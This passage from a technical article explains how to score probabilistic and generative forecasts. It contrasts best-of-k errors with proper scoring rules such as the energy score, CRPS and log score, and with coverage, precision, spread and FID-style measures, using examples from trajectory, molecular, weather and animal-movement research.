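The threshold τ should be above the success rate of guessing, and the evaluator needs enough attempts to measure success rates near it. With ten attempts per task, a model with a true success rate of 15% on each task reaches a threshold of 20% on 46% of tasks by luck. A high threshold also ignores rare successes that a user with a checker could find, so reporting only one value of τ can mislead, as can reporting only one value of k.

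## Proper scoring rules

At the junction, a 50/50 prediction gets a better best-of-6 score than the true probabilities because best-of-k error is not a proper scoring rule. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the true distribution always has the best score on average. Computing such a score requires only samples or probabilities from the model and one recorded outcome per input, which is no more data than best-of-k needs.

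### How one outcome per input tests a distribution

An evaluator needs many cars, not just one, to tell whether a 90% forecast of a right turn is correct. Suppose nine cars in ten turn right, and the evaluator scores a forecast of p by its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the car turns right and p² if it goes straight. Lower is better. When a car goes straight, the 90% forecast scores 0.81, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast scores. When a car turns right, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 and the 50% forecast still scores 0.25. Over many cars, the 90% forecast averages 0.09 and the 50% forecast averages 0.25.

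If the true probability is q, the average score works out to

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The penalty (p − q)² is zero only when the forecast p equals the true probability q. The floor q(1 − q) depends on how unpredictable the cars are, and no forecaster with the same information can score below it on average.

The number of cars needed to tell two forecasts apart depends on how different they are. The true forecast beats the coin flip by 0.16 per car on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the gap exceeds two standard errors after about nine cars. "Always turn right" scores 0.10, only 0.01 worse than the true forecast, so telling them apart takes about 144 cars.

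The argument holds even though real inputs rarely repeat. Each input has its own floor and penalty, and no penalty is negative, so overconfidence on some inputs cannot cancel underconfidence on others. The average over a large test set is lowest for a model that is right on every kind of input. The floor is usually unknown, so a proper score can rank two models on the same data but can't measure how far the better one is from perfect. If the input showed the cars' indicator lights and every driver used them, the floor would be 0 instead of 0.09.

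Zhou and colleagues stress that a strictly proper score identifies the true distribution only if the model can produce it, and that two settings of a model may give distributions too similar for a finite dataset to distinguish. They fitted two car-following simulators to repeated drives by 11 people. Among the criteria that use simulated runs, fitting with a strictly proper one gave the best predictions on held-out drives. Both simulators still produced too narrow a range of paths, because neither could reproduce the persistent disturbances in real driving.

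### The energy score, term by term

The squared gap works for two outcomes. The energy score extends it to paths, poses and anything else with a distance. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery introduced it in 2007, according to *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021). For a forecast F and a reference y, it is

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-y\rVert \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

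where X and X′ are independent samples from the forecast. The distance term is the average distance from a sample to the reference, which is the expected best-of-k error at k = 1. On its own it favours a forecast with no spread. The spread term subtracts half the average distance between two samples, which compensates a forecast for the distance that its spread adds.

The factor of one half makes the true probability the best forecast. If the unit of length is the 20 metres between the routes at the junction, the expected distance is p + q − 2pq between a sample and the car, and 2p(1 − p) between two samples. Subtracting half of the second distance from the first gives (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is the rule above. Subtracting all of it would make the best forecast 70% instead of 90%.

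| Forecast at the junction | Distance term | Spread term | Energy score | Best-of-6 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right (the truth) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.053 |
| Always right | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 61% right | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| Averaged path | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.180 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 10% right | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.478 |

Under the energy score, where lower is better, the true forecast beats the coin flip, which reverses the best-of-6 ranking. The 61% forecast that wins at best-of-6 has nearly twice the energy score of the true forecast. A deterministic predictor's spread term is zero, so its energy score is its error. Deterministic and generative models can therefore be compared in one table without giving either more attempts.

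Some versions raise both distances to a power β. The score is strictly proper for β between 0 and 2, but at β = 2 it depends only on the forecast's mean, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows. At the junction, with β = 2 and distances in metres, the averaged path, which runs between the routes where no car goes, scores 36, the same as the true forecast.

### One dimension: the CRPS

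When the outcome is a single number, the energy score is called the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Its usual formula comes from treating every point on the line as a small junction. For a threshold t, the outcome either is at most t or isn't, and the forecast gives "at most t" a probability F(t). The distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them. So the distance term adds up, over all thresholds, the probability that a sample and the outcome fall on opposite sides, and the spread term does the same for two samples. The junction algebra then applies at each threshold:

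$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}[y\le t]\big)^2\,dt$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 if y is at most t and 0 otherwise. If the true probabilities are G(t), the expected penalty exceeds its minimum by the integral of (F(t) − G(t))², which is zero only when the two distributions agree.

In the earlier example of an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, a sampler of the true distribution has a distance term of 0.333 and a spread term of 0.167, so it scores 0.167. The fixed guess of 0.5 scores 0.25. Unlike the best-of-k ranking, this ranking doesn't depend on the number of samples.

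In more than one dimension, the distance between two points is proportional to the average distance between their projections onto a line, taken over all directions. The energy score is therefore proportional to the average CRPS of the projected forecast and outcome over the same directions. It remains strictly proper because two distributions with the same projection in every direction are identical.

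### Estimating it from k samples

An evaluator with k independent samples estimates the energy score as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ES}} = \frac1k\sum_{i}\lVert x_i-y\rVert \;-\; \frac{1}{2k(k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

The second sum has k(k − 1) terms, because a sample is not paired with itself. Dividing by k² counts the k zero distances from each sample to itself and so underestimates the spread. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the score is then too high by E‖X − X′‖/(2k). For the true forecast at the junction with k = 6, this adds 0.015 and gives 0.105, which is worse than the 0.10 for always predicting a right turn. The true forecast scores better only when k is at least 10. With k(k − 1) as the divisor, extra samples make the estimate less noisy but don't change its expected value.

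The correction assumes independent draws. Suppose a model submits one designed path for each route and the evaluator divides by k(k − 1). The distance and spread terms are both 0.5, so the model gets a perfect score of 0 on every car without knowing any probabilities. Dividing by k² gives a score of 0.25, which is correct for a forecast that treats the two paths as equally likely. So k(k − 1) suits random samples from a model, and k² suits a fixed set that is itself the forecast. If the model attaches probabilities to its paths, the evaluator can weight both terms by them without sampling.

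The energy score takes longer to compute than the distance to the closest sample, because the number of pairs of samples grows with the square of k. On paths of 1,200 time steps, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.13 milliseconds for the energy score with 20 samples and 824 milliseconds with 2,000. Finding the closest sample took 0.03 and 10 milliseconds, respectively. At the k of most benchmarks, the scoring time is negligible compared with the time needed to generate the samples. In one dimension, sorting the samples avoids computing every pair. For larger problems, *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) introduced a faster but less accurate estimate that uses only some of the pairs.

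The criteria gave different estimates of a simulator's noise intensity, whose true value was 0.47. Scoring only the closest run had given 0.185. Averaging the errors of all runs gave 0, because without the spread term the best simulator has no noise. The energy score gave 0.382 from one observed path and between 0.43 and 0.47 from two to twelve paths. Its remaining error comes mostly from the small amount of data.

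### Controlled tests against best-of-k

Shahroudi and Kull also computed the energy score for their simulated three-step paths. They first asked how much each score depends on the number of samples. For a correct forecast, these are the scores multiplied by 100:

| Score | 50 samples | 100 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest sample, first step | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Energy score, first step | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
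| Closest sample, third step | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Energy score, third step | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.5 |

The energy score's small fall from 6.0 to 5.9 is an artefact of the estimator. Shahroudi and Kull divided by k², which multiplies the expected score of a correct forecast by 1 + 1/k. This inflates the score by 2% at 50 samples and by 0.3% at 300, which accounts for the fall.

In tests that shifted the mean of each step, the energy score was lowest at or very near the correct value, which the closest-sample score had not reliably identified. In tests that changed the variance, the energy score was again lowest at the correct value. The closest-sample score did not identify the correct variance either, and the average errors over all samples and over the closest tenth were lowest when the variance was too small, regardless of the number of samples.

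A further test was whether each score gave significantly different results for a correct forecast and a faulty one. The table lists p-values for the full path. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two forecasts were equally good by that score, so a low value means the score distinguishes the two forecasts.

| Fault in the forecast | minFDE | minADE | Energy score, endpoint | Energy score, whole path |
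|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step's mean too high by 0.025 | 75% | 94% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Standard deviation 0.15 instead of 0.20 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Standard deviation 0.25 instead of 0.20 | 3.4% | 87% | 30% | 6.4% |
| Mean too high and standard deviation 0.25 | 42% | 12% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Both best-of-k scores missed the shifted mean completely. minFDE seems to do better than the energy score on the forecast that is too wide, but the test is two-sided and does not show which forecast scored better. With many samples in one dimension, the closest-sample score favours a forecast about 1.4 times as wide as the truth, so the significant difference in minFDE probably favoured the faulty forecast. The comparison is also only illustrative, because Shahroudi and Kull chose the sizes of the faults by hand so that at least one score would detect them.

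The energy score gave a weak result on wide forecasts because it changes little when a forecast's width is moderately wrong. For a normal outcome in one dimension, a forecast that is 25% too wide has an expected score only 1.4% above the best possible, and one that is 25% too narrow has a score 1.8% above it. With differences this small, a small test set may not show that the true distribution scores better. Benchmarks that rank models by energy score therefore need error bars at least as much as those that use best-of-k.

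### Re-ranking real models

Shahroudi and colleagues applied the energy score to published pedestrian models, using the pretrained networks and the three ways of drawing samples that Bae and colleagues had compared. Each cell gives the minADE and then the energy score, averaged over the five standard crowd scenes:

| Model | Independent draws | Sobol sequence | Learned sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
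| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.96 |
| PECNet | 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.87 |
| SGCN | 0.35 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.21 / 0.76 |

The learned sampler, which Bae and colleagues trained on the error of the closest path, lowers minADE for every model, but only PECNet also improves on energy score. For SGCN, it cuts minADE by more than a quarter compared with the Sobol sequence but does not change the average energy score. The Sobol version has the better energy score on three scenes, the learned sampler has the better score on one, and they tie on the fifth. Social-STGCNN with the learned sampler ties for second out of nine on minADE but ranks eighth on energy score.

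These figures suggest that much of the learned sampler's gain came from placing 20 paths to suit the benchmark, and little from better probabilities. The evidence is moderate, because where SGCN's Sobol version has the better energy score, its lead is 0.01 to 0.03, and the results have no error bars. Shahroudi and colleagues say that the behaviour of the energy score at small k needs more study. They divided by k², which is the right choice here because the Sobol and learned samples are not independent draws.

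### Log-likelihood

The log score, which is also strictly proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the model gave to the recorded outcome. At the junction, the expected log score is 0.325 for the true forecast and 0.693 for a 50/50 forecast. It is infinite for a model that always predicts a right turn, because some cars go straight and the model gives that outcome zero probability.

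The log score and the energy score differ most on rare outcomes. A collapsed model that goes straight in one sample out of 1,000 has a log score of 0.692, about as bad as the coin flip. Its energy score is 0.0998, only 11% above the truth's 0.09. The log score is therefore better for catching missing modes, where it is available. The energy score is safer when a single near-impossible outcome, perhaps caused by a labelling error, shouldn't decide the ranking.

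Some models, such as normalizing flows and networks that output the parameters of a mixture of distributions, give the density directly. Likelihood then uses the data very efficiently. In the simulator experiment, the middle half of the estimates of the noise intensity spanned 0.025 with the exact likelihood and 0.221 with the energy score. The comparison favoured the likelihood, though, because Zhou and colleagues gave it the true values of all the other parameters and states without measurement error. They also note that an earlier likelihood method for such simulators had failed because it assumed independent normal errors at each time step, which did not match the simulator. The choice of formula for the density also matters. Knoche and colleagues, who train their vehicle model on likelihood, found that mixtures of generalised Gaussians did better than two other families.

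Most generative models can only produce samples, so an evaluator has to estimate the density. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump, the kernel, on each sample and adds the bumps up. The height of the total at the reference is the estimated density. The result depends on the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth. Bumps that are too narrow give a density near zero to a reference that falls between samples, and bumps that are too wide blur the forecast.

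Blurring also changes which forecast scores best. Suppose the truth is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the bumps have a standard deviation of 0.5. With many samples, the score evaluates the blurred forecast, so the best-scoring model has a standard deviation of only 0.87, which blurring widens to 1. The estimated likelihood thus rewards some overconfidence, and more of it when the bumps are wider.

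A kernel density estimate needs wider kernels in higher dimensions. Scott's rule, a common rule of thumb, sets the bandwidth to k^(−1/(d+4)) times the spread of the samples. With 20 samples, that factor is 0.61 in two dimensions and 0.90 in the 24 dimensions of a 12-step pedestrian path. Even with 1,000 samples, the 24-dimensional factor is 0.78, so the kernels are still nearly as wide as the forecast. Trajectory papers usually avoid this by estimating the density separately at each time step, which has only two dimensions. These separate estimates don't show whether positions at successive steps fit together into a path.

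The shape of the kernel also matters when samples are few. In *Social-Implicit*, Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues estimated likelihoods for mixtures of Gaussian, uniform and Gumbel distributions with three kernels, and the results varied with the kernel. The usual Gaussian kernel hardly separated the mixtures. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that it also favours models that output Gaussian mixtures, such as Trajectron++, which had by far the best kernel likelihood in their comparison. Trajectron++ also had the lowest best-of-k errors of the four models whose likelihood could be computed, so some of its lead is probably real.

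### Average Mahalanobis Distance

Mohamed and colleagues proposed a different way to use all the samples. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the centre of a distribution in units of that distribution's spread. For a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance to a reference y is

$$\mathrm{MD} = \sqrt{(y-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(y-\mu)}$$

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the observed outcome y and the mean. To get the Average Mahalanobis Distance (AMD), the evaluator fits a mixture of normal distributions to the samples at each time step, computes a version of this distance for the mixture, and averages over people and time steps.

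Their main experiment moved every sample from several published models by 1 centimetre and by 10 centimetres. The best-of-k errors stayed the same or changed very little, because the shift brings some samples closer to the reference as it moves others away. AMD and the kernel likelihood both responded. On the simulated paths, the closest-sample score also failed to detect a shifted mean. This insensitivity matters because successive leading models on these pedestrian scenes differed by about 1 centimetre in average error.

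| Model | Best-of-k average error (m) | AMD | AMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertTraj | 0.17 | 38.4 | 0.004 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.19 | 1.84 | 0.183 |
| Social-Implicit | 0.33 | 1.63 | 0.174 |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.44 | 2.39 | 0.104 |
| Social GAN | 0.58 | 2.47 | 0.361 |

AMV, the Average Maximum Eigenvalue, is the variance of the samples in the direction they vary most. ExpertTraj has the lowest best-of-k error in the table, but its samples are so tightly packed that the true position is typically dozens of standard deviations from their centre, though its AMD covers only three of the five scenes. For a calibrated normal forecast in two dimensions, the average distance would be 1.25 standard deviations. All five models are above that, which suggests that they are all somewhat overconfident, although errors in fitting the mixture could also raise the figure.

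AMD is useful for finding this kind of overconfidence, but it is not a proper score, because spreading out a model's samples can bring its AMD arbitrarily close to zero. Mohamed and colleagues introduced AMV to counter this and used the average of the two to pick the best model. That average depends on the choice of units, because AMD has none and AMV is in square metres. Suppose the true positions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres in each direction. The forecast with the lowest average has a standard deviation of 50 centimetres if the scores are calculated in metres, but 2.3 centimetres if they are calculated in centimetres. Converting the data to feet could therefore change how the same models rank.

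The assumption of normality causes a second difficulty, because the method measures distance from the overall mean of the mixture, and at the junction that mean lies between the routes. The method also needs more samples than the 20 that pedestrian benchmarks draw. In tests by Mohamed and colleagues, the fitted mean and variance stabilized only at around 1,000 samples.

The same quantities can form a proper score. Half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus half the logarithm of the determinant of Σ is, apart from a constant, the log score of a normal forecast. The logarithmic term penalizes spread by exactly the amount needed to make the score proper, and changing the units adds the same constant to every model's score. The score is still proper if the true distribution is not normal, but it depends only on the forecast's mean and covariance.

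### Use in weather, epidemic and animal forecasting

Weather forecasters adopted proper scoring rules long before trajectory researchers did, and they still use them to train and compare models. *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels* (2026) trains networks to estimate cloud properties, with uncertainty, from satellite images that feed weather models. Its main results use networks trained on the energy score, and it compares these with networks trained on squared error and the log score. The paper notes that the log score depends only on the predicted density at the recorded outcome, which critics have blamed for uninformative and less calibrated predictions.

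Epidemic modellers produce sets of simulated outbreaks, which resemble sampled paths. In *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score*, Bay, Mu and colleagues applied the energy score to projections of the 2023–2024 influenza season from the Scenario Modeling Hub, which collects projections from several modelling teams. The field usually uses the weighted interval score, which evaluates a set of prediction intervals. Bay and colleagues argue that the energy score is especially useful for combining predictions of several quantities into one number.

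*MoveBench* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2.6 million GPS locations from 110 animal species, uses the energy score as its main measure. Likelihood was rejected because it cannot be used to compare every type of model. When forecasts were scored by the average distance between predictions and the true location, the best forecast was that the animal would not move. With the energy score, most trained models beat this forecast on later movements of animals from the training data, and they usually also beat a random walk with realistic step lengths and turns. On animals that the models had not seen, most did not consistently beat the random walk.

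Energy scores are in units of distance, so long-distance migrants would dominate a plain average. Kay and colleagues divide each study's score by the average distance its animals moved, which is the energy score of the "don't move" forecast. A model that scores 1 is therefore no better than that forecast.

### Dependence between variables

A forecast can be right about each variable separately but wrong about how they vary together. In the example of the two friends, they always turn the same way, now left or right with equal probability. If the evaluator treats the pair of endpoints as one outcome with a single distance, the true forecast has an expected energy score of 3.5 metres. A model that sends each friend left or right independently scores 4.3, and one that always separates them scores 6.5. If the evaluator instead scores each friend separately and adds the results, all three forecasts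 score 5.0.

The evaluator therefore has to score the whole scene or path as one outcome to detect such faults. Even then, the energy score often responds weakly to them. Ziel and Berk simulated two variables with a true correlation of −0.8 and found that a forecast with a correlation of 0.3 changed the score by only about 5%. This confirmed a pattern that Pierre Pinson and Julija Tastu had reported in 2013. The problem gets worse in many dimensions, because the distance between two random points depends mainly on the total variance of all the coordinates, which correlations do not change.

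One remedy is to add the variogram score, which compares the difference between the values at two time steps, such as the distance a car travels from one to the other, with the difference the forecast expects, for every pair of time steps. Zhou and colleagues use it alongside the energy score because the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. If the two scores favour clearly different settings of a model, the model probably has the wrong dependence over time. Ziel and Berk also tested a copula energy score, designed to respond to dependence, which changed much more than the ordinary energy score when the correlation was wrong. A larger change is only an advantage if the score's random variation doesn't grow with it.

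*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* reports a related criticism, that the energy score can't distinguish a good representation of a distribution from a very sparse one. This is because a fixed set of k random draws from the true distribution has an expected energy score 1 + 1/k times that of the full distribution, so a forecast of 20 draws scores only 5% worse on average.

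### The distance, and the single sample

Strict propriety applies only to what the distance measures. An energy score on endpoints is strictly proper for endpoints, but a model can get the best possible value with impossible routes to those endpoints. For images, a distance between learned features tests only the distribution of those features. pastax, a code library for trajectory forecasts, uses straight-line distance by default and accepts any user-supplied distance function, but strict propriety does not hold for every function. A weighted sum of proper scores is still proper if no weight is negative, so an evaluator can combine an endpoint score with a whole-path score.

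The energy score is also a poor measure of whether an individual sample is believable. At the junction, the averaged path scores 0.18, better than the coin flip's 0.25, although no car ever follows the averaged path and real cars take every path the coin flip produces. The score penalises being 2 metres off nine times in ten less than predicting the wrong road half the time. That ranking is reasonable for a planner that needs the next car's approximate position, but wrong for someone generating video of the junction.

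## Measures of coverage, spread and realism

A best-of-k score depends only on the output closest to the reference, so the other outputs can be arbitrarily bad without changing it. *Graph-based Spatial Transformer with Memory Replay for Multi-future Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Li, Pagnucco and Song, 2022) gives an example with five real futures for one pedestrian and eight predicted paths. Even when the evaluator scores the closest prediction to each of the five futures, only two of the eight predictions affect the score.

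The energy score and likelihood use more of the forecast, but each gives a single number that doesn't identify the forecast's faults. Each measure below tests for one fault. The measures need different data, and any of them can improve without the model getting better.

| Measure | Data it needs | An easy way to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: real outcomes with an output nearby | Several real outcomes per input | Draw more samples, or scatter them |
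| Precision: outputs with a real outcome nearby | Several real outcomes per input | Repeat one safe output |
| Spread: distance between outputs | Only the outputs | Add noise |
| Distance between the sets of real and generated outputs | Many real and generated outputs | Train on the features used for the comparison |
| Plausibility checks | A map or a list of rules | Predict only cautious, ordinary behaviour |
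| Driving results | A planner and a simulator | Tune the predictor to that planner |

### Coverage and precision

Suppose an input has J real outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_J$ and the model draws k samples $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The evaluator chooses a threshold δ for what counts as near. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf 1\Big[\min_i d(x_i,y_j)\le\delta\Big], \qquad \text{precision} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\Big[\min_j d(x_i,y_j)\le\delta\Big]$$

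where the indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Many papers call coverage "recall".

Suppose three people left the same building and stopped 0, 10 and 20 metres along the street. A model predicts six stopping points, at 9, 10.5, 11, 11.5, 15 and 21 metres, and a sample counts as near an outcome if it is within 2 metres. The outcomes at 10 and 20 metres have a sample near them and the one at 0 doesn't, so coverage is 2/3. Five of the six samples are near a real outcome, so precision is 5/6.

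The evaluator can also average the smallest distances instead of counting hits. The distances from each real outcome to its nearest sample are 9, 0.5 and 1 metres, which average 3.5. The distances from each sample to its nearest real outcome average 1.67 metres. The first average is the best-of-6 score averaged over three references, so best-of-k already measures something like coverage. The second average adds a measure of precision.

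Six copies of the guess "10 metres" have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 1/3. Six guesses spaced evenly from 0 to 20 metres, chosen without knowing where people stop, have a coverage of 100% and a precision of 4/6. Reporting both numbers lets readers detect both tricks. The scores also depend on the threshold, and with a threshold of 10 metres the original six samples score 100% on both. *GeoMol* (2021) points out that a large threshold penalises only large errors, while a small threshold also penalises small ones.

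Neither number depends on how common each outcome is. If 98 people in 100 stopped at 10 metres, the stops at 0 and 20 metres would still make up two thirds of the coverage score.

### Molecular shapes

Chemists are in a better position than traffic researchers because they can compute many of the shapes, called conformers, that a molecule takes, and compare a model's conformers with all of them. *Zatom-2* (2026), for example, counts a reference conformer as covered if a generated one is within 1.25 ångströms of it, measured as the root mean square distance between matching atoms. It reports higher precision but lower coverage for its model than for GO-Flow, a specialised model.

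*EVA-Flow* (Yan, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) collects results for drug-like molecules at a threshold of 0.75 ångströms. For each molecule, every model generated twice as many conformers as there were references. Fixing the number matters because coverage, like a best-of-k score, can rise but not fall as a model draws more samples.

| Model | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Torsional Diffusion | 72.7% | 55.2% |
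| MCF-L | 84.7% | 66.8% |
| ETFlow, as published | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| ETFlow, retrained by Yan and colleagues | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| EVA-Flow | 72.1% | 70.7% |

MCF-L finds more of the real shapes than the published ETFlow but also produces more wrong ones. It might suit someone who can check each shape with a quick physics calculation, while someone who will use the shapes unchecked might prefer ETFlow. Retraining ETFlow lowered its coverage by 8.3 points, which is more than the gap between the two leading models, so small differences in such tables deserve little weight.

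Sometimes only one reference shape is available, such as the shape a drug takes when bound to a protein. For these cases, Yan and colleagues generated four conformers per molecule. Coverage is then the share of molecules for which at least one of the four is close to the reference, which is a best-of-4 score with a threshold. Precision is harder to interpret, because a generated shape that matches a different real conformer counts as an error. For isolated molecules, EVA-Flow's precision was 46% against a single reference and 71% against all known conformers. The two tests used different versions of the data, so the single reference may not explain the whole difference.

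### Several futures for one pedestrian

Real footage records only one future for each situation. To collect several, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, rebuilt seven filmed scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They chose a pedestrian in each of 127 situations and picked about three sensible destinations, such as a car or the entrance of a building. Annotators watched the first five seconds, then had 10.4 seconds to steer the pedestrian to a given destination without a collision. This produced 750 paths, an average of 5.9 per situation.

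Liang and colleagues scored 20 predictions per situation by finding the closest one to each real path and averaging the errors. Their own model, Multiverse, had an average error of 166 pixels over all camera views. Social GAN had 184, and Next, a deterministic model whose single path they copied 20 times, had 182. So 20 different paths from Social GAN did no better on average error than one from Next, although Next also used images of the scene. At the end of the path, Social GAN had the lower error, 338 pixels against 352.

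The researchers chose the destinations, so Forking Paths shows which futures are possible but not how often people choose them. Multiverse also had the best likelihood on the data, but that likelihood measures agreement with the researchers' mix of destinations, which may differ from the mix pedestrians choose.

Li and colleagues proposed a further measure for this dataset, the Percentage of Trajectory Usage. It is the number of different predictions that are closest to at least one real path, divided by the number of real paths. In their illustration, two different predictions are closest to the five real paths, so the score is 40%. When closeness was measured by average error, their model scored 49%, compared with 47% for Multiverse and 43% to 45% for two versions of Social GAN.

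A model that predicted exactly one good path to each destination would score about 50%, because there are about half as many destinations as real paths. To score higher, it would have to reproduce differences between people walking to the same place. The measure also does not account for how far the samples are from the real outcomes. In the stopping example, the score is 100% because each real outcome has a different closest sample, even though the sample closest to the first outcome is 9 metres away.

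### Why one recorded outcome is not enough

When an input has only one recorded outcome, coverage for that input is either 0 or 1. The average over the test set estimates how often the model's samples include the recorded outcome, but it cannot measure how many of the possible outcomes the samples include for any particular input.

At the junction where 90% of cars turn right, a model that always predicts a right turn has 90% coverage over the test set, even though it covers only one of the two possible routes for each car. The perfect model's coverage with six samples is 94.7%, which looks like a small improvement.

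Precision ranks the perfect model below the one that always turns right. On average, 82% of the perfect model's samples match the recorded car, compared with 90% for the other model. The perfect model scores lower because its samples on the route the recorded car didn't take count as mistakes, even though other cars do take that route. An evaluator could avoid this by pooling all the cars from the same junction and treating them as several outcomes of one input. This works only if the cars' approaches are so alike that the model should give them the same forecast, and few datasets have enough such cases.

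### Spread

Spread measures don't require real outcomes. The simplest is the average distance between pairs of samples, which also appears in the second term of the energy score. Li and colleagues describe another, the average distance from each sample to the nearest other sample. A stricter version uses only the distance between the closest pair.

Adding noise increases all of these on average. Suppose a model puts every sample on the right-turn route, then adds normal noise with standard deviation τ to each one along both ground axes. Two samples are then $\sqrt{\pi}\,\tau$, or about 1.8τ, apart on average. With τ = 2 metres, the average distance is 3.5 metres, so noise around one route scores almost the same as the perfect model's forecast of two routes, which scores 3.6. With τ = 10 metres, the noisy model's average distance is about five times the perfect model's.

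The closest-pair version also has the opposite fault. If cars on the same route end at the same point, any three samples from the perfect model include two that coincide, so the model scores zero.

Because spread is easy to produce, papers usually report it alongside accuracy. In *CRITERIA*, Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023) compared five vehicle models' three-second predictions on Argoverse. They argue that endpoint distances favour models that predict long paths, since paths that travel further end further apart. They therefore also measured the average angle between pairs of paths and the average difference in how far the paths advance at each time step. Before measuring the second, they cut off any part of a path that would need unrealistic acceleration.

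| Model | minFDE (lower is better) | Closest pair of endpoints | Angle between paths | Difference in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 0.96 | 0.40 | 9.8 | 6.17 |
| LaneGCN | 1.08 | 3.79 | 11.4 | 6.64 |
| FTGN | 1.08 | 2.51 | 14.2 | 6.90 |
| MMTransformer | 1.08 | 4.51 | 12.1 | 7.03 |
| TNT | 1.73 | 10.83 | 13.8 | 6.50 |

HiVT is the most accurate model and has the least spread on every measure. TNT is the least accurate and has by far the most spread in its endpoints, but it ranks fourth on the difference-in-advance measure. Chen and colleagues conclude that TNT tends to generate longer paths. They suggest choosing a model with balanced results, such as MMTransformer or LaneGCN, but note that the right balance depends on the use.

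Some papers combine accuracy and spread into one number by dividing the average endpoint error of all samples by the smallest error. Like the gap between DeltaWorld's best and averaged scores, this ratio rises when samples other than the best one get worse.

### Comparing whole sets of outputs

Image and video researchers often check whether the generated set as a whole looks like the real set, instead of comparing each output with a paired reference. They pass every image through a pretrained network and compare the resulting lists of numbers, called features. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods and reports tests of them on images.

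The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) summarises each set of features by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, as if both sets followed normal distributions. The distance between the real set r and the generated set g is

$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

For one-dimensional Gaussians, the squared Fréchet distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The Fréchet Video Distance uses features from a network that takes in whole clips, so it responds to motion as well as appearance. Villegas and colleagues used it for their comparison on driving footage.

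The Fréchet distance is zero whenever the means and covariances match, even if the distributions differ. Suppose 90% of cars at a junction turn right and end at 0 metres, while 10% go straight and end at 20 metres. The endpoints have a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 6. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a Fréchet distance of 0 from the true distribution, but only a quarter of its samples land within 2 metres of either endpoint.

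Set-level precision and recall separate two faults that FID mixes together, unrealistic outputs and missing ones. The evaluator draws a ball around each real image in the feature space, just large enough to reach its m-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

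Density and coverage are a later pair of measures that use only the balls around real images. Density counts how many of those balls each generated image falls into and divides by m, so outputs in crowded regions score higher. Coverage is the share of those balls that contain at least one generated image.

For a perfect model with as many generated images as real ones, the expected coverage can be worked out. A ball is empty only if the m nearest images to its centre are all real, and each has about a 1/2 chance of being real. So

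$$\text{expected coverage}\approx 1-2^{-m}$$

A perfect model would score 0.50 for m = 1, 0.88 for m = 3 and 0.97 for m = 5. Vashist and colleagues measured the same values for iMF-XL/2, a model that generates an image in one step. However, several other models clearly beat it when the comparison uses features from a different network.

Coverage also changes little when a model's probabilities are wrong. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) explains that in a crowded region, a few generated samples can fall inside the balls around many real samples, so adding more samples there may not raise the score. The formula above extends to the junction if the cars on each route end at slightly different points. With m = 5 and large sets, coverage is 0.97 for the perfect model, 0.90 for the coin flip and 0.88 for the model that always turns right. *CADMA*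 (2026) similarly argues that recall measures based on geometry can give a high score to a model that covers the real distribution poorly.

### Recent tests of the set-level measures

Vashist and colleagues give an example of two different pentagons of points that match perfectly by all the measures above. Precision, recall and coverage are 1 and density is 2.5 because each pentagon's points fall inside the other's balls. The Fréchet distance is 0 because the pentagons have the same mean and covariance.

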